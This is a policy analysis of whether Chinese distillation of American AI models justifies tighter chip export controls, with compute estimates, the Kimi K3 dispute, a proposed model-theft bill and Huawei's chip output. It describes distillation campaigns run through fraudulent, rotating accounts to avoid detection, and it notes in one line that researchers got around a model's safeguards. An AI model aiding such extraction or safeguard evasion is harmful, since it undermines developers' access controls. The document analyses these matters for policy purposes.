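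Reinforcement learning limits what distillation can add. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two methods by training small models on the same set of problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than distilled models, and models trained with distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. The researchers could test the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They also ranked the models by performance rather than by how much computing power the training used, which matters more to a company that is short of chips.

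The combination works because examples from a teacher can make the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. If a model solves a certain kind of problem only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts at a problem is just 1.6%, so the developer uses nearly all its computing power on failed attempts from which the model learns nothing. If the teacher's examples first raise the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%.

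A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that distillation provides little beyond this early help. On this view, the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the hard part is building good problems and reliable checks. A model can also get started without a teacher. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though this was less efficient and produced some odd results.

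That experiment is good evidence that Chinese developers can build reasoning models without copying American reasoning. It didn't completely exclude other models' output, because the model started from V3, which was trained on AI-written text from the web and, according to the agencies, on distilled data. Working without a teacher model also makes for a slow start and takes more computing power, which is a nuisance for a company with plenty of chips but may determine whether the project is feasible for one with few.

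In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, Xu (2026) attributes the practice to a shortage of data. After visiting most of China's leading AI developers, he reports that the country has no equivalent of the American companies that pay experts to write training examples. He argues that independent developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distill to fill this gap, while large technology companies have less need to distill because they have data from their other businesses. He expects that ending distillation would set some developers back only temporarily, because China could fairly easily build its own industry for producing training examples.

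The accusation against Alibaba fits this explanation poorly. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, yet its alleged campaign was bigger than those of the other three companies in Anthropic's disclosures combined. Either its own data is less useful for training than Xu supposes, or distillation is so cheap that even a company with other options will use it. The Zyphra researcher's *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* supports the second possibility, since it describes answers from a model as vastly cheaper than those from human experts. If so, companies that rely heavily on distillation do so because it is cheap, and they may still be able to do without it.

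The US government has given different accounts of how well distillation works. In April 2026, five months before the agencies called distillation the core of Chinese development, the White House said in a memo that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected tests. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that companies relying on distillation build on "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Chinese models are heavily distilled and also worse than they look.

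But some Chinese models are better than the memo suggests. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) gives the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as an example. If a student model outperforms its teachers at a task, its developer must have added something beyond distillation, such as reinforcement learning or better data.

The evidence fits Epoch AI's several-fold saving better than the agencies' claim about the core of Chinese development. If an American company has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese rival, and distillation lets the rival get three times as much from its chips, the rival still has the equivalent of less than a third of the American company's computing power. The average benefit over time may be smaller, because it depends on the teacher model having a skill the student lacks. In February 2026, Lambert thought Claude's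 ability to carry out long tasks was worth copying because no other model quite matched it, but expected that advantage to fade within months.

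## Whether distillation is a reason to restrict hardware

A developer doesn't need AI chips to collect answers from Claude, because the model runs in data centers that Anthropic uses. Supporters of tighter export controls still cite distillation as a reason. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy organization, calls distillation a loophole that lets China get around the chip controls by copying American models instead of training its own. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from an AI policy think tank, asks the Commerce Department to consider distillation when it decides which chips and chipmaking machines China may buy.

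The argument has four premises:

1. Chinese developers distill American models on a large scale.
2. Distillation makes their models much better.
3. They need many chips to turn the answers into a competitive model.
4. Tighter controls would leave them with fewer chips.

If all four are true, tighter controls would reduce what Chinese developers gain from distillation. The evidence that they distill is fairly good, and the best estimate is that distillation reduces the computing power they need several-fold. Whether tighter controls would reduce their supply of chips depends mostly on smuggling and rentals. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many chips a developer needs once it has the answers.

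### How many chips a student model needs

Researchers estimate the computing power that training takes with a rule of thumb:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the count includes only these active parameters.

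Take a student with 32 billion active parameters. Its developer pretrains it on 15 trillion tokens of text, then fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers:

Pretraining: 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion = 2.9 × 10^24 operations

Fine-tuning: 6 × 32 billion × 10 billion = 1.9 × 10^21 operations

If an H100 completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical 16-bit speed, the fine-tuning takes about 1,300 chip-hours and the pretraining about 2 million. A server with eight H100s could do the fine-tuning in a week but would need 28 years for the pretraining.

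No realistic export control can stop the fine-tuning. The 56 restricted chips that Kondi found in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes could do it in about a day. Even fine-tuning on 400 billion tokens of teacher data, the top of Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together, would take about 53,000 chip-hours, less than 3% of the chip-hours for pretraining.

Reinforcement learning takes more chip time than fine-tuning, because the student has to write many attempts at each problem. Suppose the developer uses a million problems, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. Writing a token takes only two operations per parameter, but memory bandwidth slows the chips down. If they work at a tenth of their training speed, writing the attempts takes about 71,000 chip-hours, and training on them takes another 21,000. The total of about 92,000 chip-hours is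 roughly 70 times what the fine-tuning takes.

The company then has to run the model for its customers. On the same assumptions, serving 100 billion tokens a day would require about 1,900 chips running around the clock.

| Step | H100-hours | What a chip limit could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the teacher's answers | None | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion teacher tokens | 1,300 | Almost nothing |
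| Reinforcement learning on 160 billion tokens | 92,000 | How many rounds the developer can afford |
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 2 million | The size and number of models |
| Serving 100 billion tokens a day for a year | 16 million | The number of users |

The table supports the premise that training a student model takes many chips, but a national chip limit wouldn't prevent the training of any one model of this size. Two thousand H100s could finish the pretraining in six weeks, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Fewer chips would mean fewer and smaller models, and less room for failed experiments.

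A developer can also skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model, as DeepSeek did with Alibaba's Qwen. One company's pretraining can therefore support many student models. Controls aimed at particular companies can't easily stop this spread, according to an analysis cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

### Whether distillation makes chips matter less

A developer that wants to match the leading models can't rely on an old base model for long. A Chinese company must build a fairly powerful system before it can use an American model's answers, according to a New York Times article linked in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026).

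IAPS argues that advanced chips let distillers expand their campaigns and make better use of the answers they collect. Chips do help distillers use the answers, but collecting more of them takes accounts and money, not chips. IAPS also points out that a company that rents chips abroad frees its chips in China for other work. Its main example is V4, which DeepSeek reportedly trained in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and probably also with distilled data. If both reports are true, DeepSeek still needed advanced chips even with distilled data.

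Opponents of the argument reply that distillation lowers the computing power a developer needs, and that it happens through accounts that chip rules don't cover. Both points are correct, but chips still matter when a developer needs less computing power. If a Chinese company has a tenth of an American rival's computing power and distillation triples what it gets from each chip, its effective computing power is 30% of the rival's. Halving its chips would reduce that to 15%, while ending its distillation would reduce it to 10%.

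In this example, distillation triples what the company gets from each chip, which strengthens the case for chip controls. But losing the teacher model would still hurt the company more than losing half its chips. If distillation only doubled what it got from each chip, the two losses would do equal harm.

The actual saving from distillation won't stay constant. A company that loses chips may distill more to compensate, since the teacher model's answers are cheap, and this would weaken the effect of the chip limit. But the saving shrinks as the student model catches up with the teacher.

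Supporters of the controls also cite distillation when critics say the controls must have failed because Chinese models keep improving. If copying explains much of the improvement, the improvement doesn't prove that Chinese developers had all the chips they wanted. This is a fair defense of the existing controls but gives no reason to add new ones. Supporters also weaken their case if they credit distillation with too much, because taking away more chips would hardly slow a developer that could use distillation to match the best models with very few.

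### The debate over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and both sides of the debate treated it as evidence. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Moonshot said K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but consistently beat the other models it tested.

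SCSP reports that K3 scores 158 and Fable 5 scores 163 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. That five-point gap is smaller than the roughly nine-point gap between the best American and Chinese models in November 2025, but larger than the roughly three-point gap in January 2025. SCSP warns that such scores can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

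Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* described the release as a seeming triumph for China despite the restrictions on chips. It quoted a Chinese blogger who wrote that "this level of quality can't be achieved through distillation". On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, which another model may pick up when trained on that text. Watermarks would be useful evidence if the government published its tests. But the web contains a lot of text from American models, so a Chinese model could also pick up traces of them there.

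The next day, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable through an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) points out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that he did not explain how the government knew this. Fable had only recently been released, and pretraining a large model takes weeks or months, so Fable's answers could have shaped the last stages of K3's training but probably not most of its pretraining.

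Kratsios also said that Moonshot had trained its models on Blackwell servers, which it had either newly acquired or used through Thailand. This part of the accusation matters more for chip policy, but it is evidence of smuggling or rentals and would matter just as much if Moonshot had never sent a request to Claude. K3 would be a better test of the argument that distillation justifies restricting hardware if Moonshot had used only chips it could legally buy, because the government could then ask whether having fewer of them would have held it back.

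In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) says he thinks distillation helps Chinese developers but explains less of their progress than many in Washington believe. He writes that DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot itself developed its earlier method for coordinating many AI agents. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. His view fits the evidence better than either the blogger's claim or the idea that K3 is mainly a copy.

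Moonshot planned to publish K3's parameters on July 27, which weakens the argument that a chip shortage limits how many people can use a distilled model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that an open-weight model can spread widely even if its developer doesn't have enough hardware to serve everyone. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would fill the memory of 35 H100s. A military laboratory could get that many regardless of Moonshot's supply.

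Many participants in the debate have a financial stake in it. American AI companies have pressed policymakers to make copying harder, and cheap open-weight models compete with the services they sell. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), one commentator argued that the companies' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against such models unless they saw a serious threat. Limits on China's access to chips would hold back the same competitors.

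Nvidia has the opposite interest. Jensen Huang said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones, according to Fedasiuk. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open-weight model, whoever trained it, and it would lose sales if fear of distillation led to tighter controls. The investor Bill Gurley argued that licensing open models would go against free-market principles. Startups that build on free models have lower costs, which benefits their investors. Moonshot benefits if customers believe that K3 is its own work.

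These interests are a reason to ask each side for evidence, but they don't make either side's claims false. Johnson adds that American companies built their models largely on other people's writing and code, which critics say the companies took almost entirely without consent or payment. This makes the companies' complaint about theft less sympathetic, but it doesn't affect whether a chip limit would work.

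### Remedies aimed at distillation itself

A chip limit affects distillation only indirectly, so policymakers have to compare it with measures that target the accounts used for distillation and the model answers those accounts collect. Nobody expects those measures to work perfectly. Fedasiuk considers a ban on distillation unenforceable because any customer can save a model's answers and train on them later. He would punish the fraud that Chinese companies use to get access rather than distillation itself.

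AI companies can check who their customers are before allowing heavy use. If each account is limited to a million tokens a day, a developer with 1,000 accounts can collect 10 billion tokens in 10 days. With only 10 accounts, it would need almost three years, and by then the teacher model would be out of date. Checks can therefore be worthwhile even if some accounts get through. But they slow down honest customers, and they can't prevent a customer with a genuine account from passing on the answers.

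Another defense is to alter the model's responses. American companies already hide the model's full reasoning, though student models still learn from the summaries. Shorter explanations would give a student less to learn from but would also make the product worse for everyone else. Watermarks needn't make the product worse, but they only help to identify a copy after someone has made it. A student that learned from poor answers can also recover through reinforcement learning, as the title of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* suggests. That recovery takes chips, so a chip limit could make altered responses a more effective defense.

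Sharing data about attacks is probably the easiest improvement to make. A reseller that loses its accounts at one company can move to another, and the second company won't recognize it unless the first passes on what it found. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law limits what they share. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission resolved a similar uncertainty in cybersecurity by saying that antitrust law should not block legitimate information sharing.

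A bipartisan bill would allow more sharing of information about AI (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). Senators Schiff and Banks also offered a similar measure as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill (Congressional Record). In October 2026, another bipartisan group proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

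The government can also restrict access to the teacher model. According to Fortune, it temporarily put export controls on Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai predicts that American controls and sanctions will increasingly target models and algorithms. Such controls would directly reduce the supply of answers available for distillation, but they would also cut off honest foreign customers, and resellers with American accounts might still get around them.

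Entity List designations come closest to chip policy, because they punish distillation by restricting goods. But Chinese developers already need a license for advanced chips, so a listing would change little about their access to them. It also might not stop a company from buying a model's answers, since BIS has long treated the use of software over the internet as a service, not an export. BIS listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company has continued to release strong models.

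A listing deters a company only if it has something to lose. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell H200s to China case by case, so it could refuse sales to companies that distill through fraudulent accounts. A complete ban on chip sales would remove that threat and so weaken one of the penalties for distillation.

Financial sanctions, which block a company's property and transactions, would be a harsher penalty than the Entity List. Just Security's article recommends starting with the Entity List and keeping sanctions in reserve. Sanctions would affect payments and hosting, and would raise difficult questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

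### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would organize several of these remedies. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on April 15, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session a week later. The bill would not change the general controls on hardware, although FDD Action promotes it together with bills on chips.

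The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that have extracted the abilities of American closed models or supplied fraudulent accounts for that purpose. Officials would name the extractors on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Within 210 days, a committee of agencies would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List. The president could also block their property. AI companies would get a confidential channel for reporting attacks to the Commerce Department.

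Critics object most to the definition of an attack. Under the bill as introduced, a company commits one if it extracts a model's abilities without permission by getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms of service that forbid training on the answers. The last condition could cover a Canadian startup that paid for its account under its real name. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill in general but considers this definition too broad. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes a narrower version that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That version would cover the conduct that Anthropic reported and leave ordinary contract disputes to the courts.

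The proposed list has a problem with evidence too. The government couldn't publish an AI company's confidential information on it without that company's permission, so outsiders might see an accusation without the reasons for it. One proposal would require a public summary of the evidence in each case, and the errors in the September advisory on distillation are a good reason to require one. Just Security expresses hope that the assessments will establish how much each Chinese developer depends on distillation, which the public record doesn't yet show. Knowing this would help settle how much a chip limit could achieve.

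Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill in June, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its defense bill on July 22 (House Select Committee on China, *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283. Even if the bill became law at the end of 2026, the committee's vote on the Entity List would not be due until late July 2027, a year after the dispute over K3.

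## What the controls do to China's computing power and models

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, even counting the chips they smuggle and rent. Rhodium Group estimates that American companies have about 6 times as much. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, looked at where chips end up and report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7. Adding the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms rent abroad lowers the ratio to about 5.

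The best Chinese models nevertheless trail the best American ones by only a few months. So the controls could be limiting China's supply of chips without setting its models back much.

### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips that are, on average, about seven times as powerful. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, roughly 25 times as much. Even at the most favorable end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei, Huawei would make only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

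Huawei's newest Ascend chip, the 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Somala and Bye therefore put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). But the version of the 950 with the best memory has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100 and half as much as Nvidia's B300. Huawei's chips are thus more competitive for running models than for training them.

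Huawei is limited partly because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its latest generation, Rubin. Huawei can make up for this with bigger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain defects. If 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter pieces would work at the same defect rate.

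The tighter limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. China's own memory makers have only begun large-scale production of HBM.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Number of chips |
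|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory that the company can no longer buy legally. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls its estimate of memory smuggling speculative, but its estimate of Huawei's total chip output for 2026 matches the 1.5 million chips that The Wall Street Journal reports Huawei expects to ship.

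### Huawei's roadmap

In September 2025, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, promised a new generation of chips every year, each with double the computing power of the last, according to InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. Even if Huawei keeps to its schedule, its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would only come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024.

Huawei also plans to connect more chips into one system. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's new systems link up to 8,192 chips, but distant chips share slower connections. This works if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighboring chips, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well it does this.

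In the long term, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its chips, starting with the Ascend chip due in 2030. American controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, sold 27% of its output to China in early 2025 and 45% by the end of the year. Even so, Nvidia expects to stack denser layers two years before Huawei.

Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic case in which China increases its production of memory wafers for HBM 18-fold between 2026 and 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with the nearly 100 million that Nvidia would make in 2028.

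### The Horinger data center

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They also estimated which chips Huawei had available when each building opened.

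The estimate for the Horinger site in China was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, is the world's largest and has about 14 times as much computing power. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

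Horinger draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while an eight-chip H200 server needs about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. China can supply the extra electricity, and it also has plenty of data centers. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States, only 2.3 times as much. Many of these data centers hold ordinary servers, but the comparison suggests that China is shorter of chips than of data center space.

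### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In the technical report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models and blamed this on having less training compute. Companies seldom volunteer a weakness of their product, so this is fairly good evidence that a shortage of compute held the model back.

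Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research for its next models. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes other Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations at about the same time.

Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim by one of the company's executives that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells chips, and its customers' experience has been mixed. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

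Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If the chips were Ascend 910Cs, they would have about as much computing power as 38,000 H100s. In theory, that is plenty to train a large model, so the claim depends mainly on whether the software could keep so many chips working together. If it did, Chinese hardware has improved since DeepSeek's attempt.

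### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis compares two policies. Under strict enforcement, the United States would stop smuggling, enforce its limits on remote access and withdraw the licenses for H200 sales. Under the transactional policy, it would make deals with China and let Chinese firms rent computing power through the large American cloud companies. Rhodium thinks neither policy makes sense unless the United States stops smuggling and unregulated rentals.

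The results for 2030 also depend on how well China expands its own chip production, so Rhodium gives two figures for each policy.

| Policy | Compute gap in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027 only if it worked, and the slow investigation of Megaspeed gives some reason to doubt that it would. If enforcement removed half as much Chinese computing power as Rhodium assumes, the gap would rise from a factor of 6 to about 8.

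By 2030, Chinese chip production would matter as much as American policy. Under strict enforcement, Chinese firms would have 6% as much computing power as the United States if production is weak and 20% if it is strong. Epoch AI's figures suggest that 20% would be hard to reach. Other Chinese chip designers would add to Huawei's output, but reaching it would probably still require something close to Epoch AI's optimistic case for memory.

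Estimates of the American lead also depend on what is counted. Rhodium compares all the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. IFP had earlier compared only the computing power each country would add in 2026. It estimated an American advantage of 31 to 1 with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, but less than 4 to 1 if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip. A new supply of chips changes the ratio of one year's additions much more than the ratio of total computing power.

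Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of its two policies. Fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House would keep the United States from committing to either one, while China continued to build its own industry.

### The small lag in models

The usual way to measure the lag is to take a Chinese model's score and find when an American model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led the index with 368.

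When Moonshot published the model's parameters on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since, and will until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these lags don't suggest that Chinese developers are falling further behind.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average at about four months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Barry made this comparison before Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were released, so the choice of model may explain part of the difference from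 Raschka's figure.

The British government's AI Security Institute has since tested the newer model, K3.1 Pro, and found that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, four to five months before K3.1 Pro came out. In July, the institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

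All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could make the real American lead longer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different periods, since each benchmark reflects what developers cared about when they wrote it. They still judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing but only level with China in models.

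### How a large compute gap can produce a small lag

Computing power grows so fast that a country with far less of it than the United States may be only a fairly short time behind. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a sixth of the American total has what the United States had about 18 months earlier.

Better training methods shorten the delay further, because published ideas cross borders more easily than chips do. Suppose that new methods triple what every chip can achieve each year, and that Chinese developers learn them immediately. Effective computing power then grows about tenfold a year, and the lag is:

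Lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(10)

A sixfold gap in computing power gives a lag of 0.78 years, or about nine months. Distillation can shorten the lag further. If it triples what Chinese developers get from each chip, the sixfold gap becomes, in effect, a twofold one.

| Compute gap | Lag without distillation | Lag with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 months | 4 months |
| 12 | 13 months | 7 months |

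These are illustrations, not forecasts, since new methods take time to spread and nobody knows exactly how much distillation helps. But they show that the measured lag of three to seven months is about what one would expect from a sixfold compute gap. They also suggest that strict enforcement would have a modest effect, since on these assumptions doubling the compute gap adds less than four months to the lag.

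The compute gap is also a difference between national totals, while a benchmark tests a single model. A training run of 10^26 operations, about 35 times the pretraining in the earlier example of a student model, would take 50,000 H100s about two months at the same efficiency. Those chips are less than 2% of the roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to Chinese firms, so a few Chinese developers can each do a run this large if they give it priority.

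The shortage would then appear in experiments and in service to customers, as Lin's complaint suggests. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (May 2025) made this argument, predicting that China would match American models that year but that the United States would gain more from AI because it had more chips to run it on. Two months later, CNAS (2025) predicted that the gap in models should widen as the controls took effect. By December 2026, Chinese models had not caught up, and their lag had not clearly grown.

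Delays may explain part of this. Developers trained their 2026 models on chips acquired over several years, including the H20s that Nvidia sold legally and the smuggled and rented chips that make up about half of China's total. A shortage that began in late 2026 would affect later models.

Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a good model, either. Amazon can buy Nvidia's chips freely and designs its own, and its Ergo is the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison. Yet Ergo was 177 days behind the leading closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Skill, data and a company's priorities can outweigh a large difference in computing power.

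The small lag is therefore poor evidence that the controls have failed, since Chinese developers who do this well with a sixth of the computing power might be level or ahead if they had more. But the lag does weaken the claim that the controls have secured a long American lead.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

The main strategic objection to the controls is that they push China to develop its own versions of the technology it can't buy. Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would speed this up, while continued sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In April 2026 Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The American Action Forum says foreign companies can take business that American suppliers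 have to give up, as Besi's growing sales to China illustrate.

The argument is most convincing about software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because the best AI developers use them constantly and report what goes wrong. Epoch AI thinks the same could happen at Huawei, because developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's Ascend chips. The problems they run into would show Huawei what to fix, and better software would attract more developers. Chinese companies may also share more about their models with Huawei than American ones do with Nvidia. But Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's.

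The argument that the controls help Huawei by increasing demand for its chips is less convincing about how many chips Huawei can make, because memory supply, not demand, limits its output. Extra sales would bring in money for factories, but Chinese chipmakers still couldn't buy the lithography machines that the controls block. Beijing also set targets for domestic chips in its 2015 *Made in China 2025* plan, seven years before the first AI chip controls.

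Rhodium's scenarios can be used to test the case where the objection is entirely right, with strict enforcement making Chinese production strong and a transactional policy keeping it weak. The compute gap in 2030 is then 5 under both policies, but strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger advantage in the years before, with a gap of 12 instead of 7 in 2027. If American policy has only a limited effect on Chinese production, the gap would also be larger under strict enforcement in 2030.

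But even if the gap in 2030 were the same under both policies, China's position would differ. After strict enforcement, most of China's computing power would come from its own chips, and its factories could keep expanding. After a transactional policy, much of it would sit in data centers run by American companies, which could cut off the service. Someone who cares most about the 2030s could therefore reasonably prefer the transactional policy. That preference assumes that the United States would be willing to use its influence and that China would not build its own chip industry in the meantime anyway.

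### What happened to the H200 sales

The H200 was a test of the idea that chip sales keep China dependent. President Trump agreed to allow the sales in December 2025, and BIS's new licensing policy followed on January 13, 2026. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 as just below the frontier. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

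Opponents of H200 sales to China expected very large shipments. McGuire calculated in a CFR analysis that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by early November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports sales of $2.4 billion, based on Nvidia's own figures. That may imply 70,000 to 80,000 chips, if all were H200s sold at the prices paid in the smuggling cases. Either number of chips amounts to less than 3% of the computing power available to Chinese firms.

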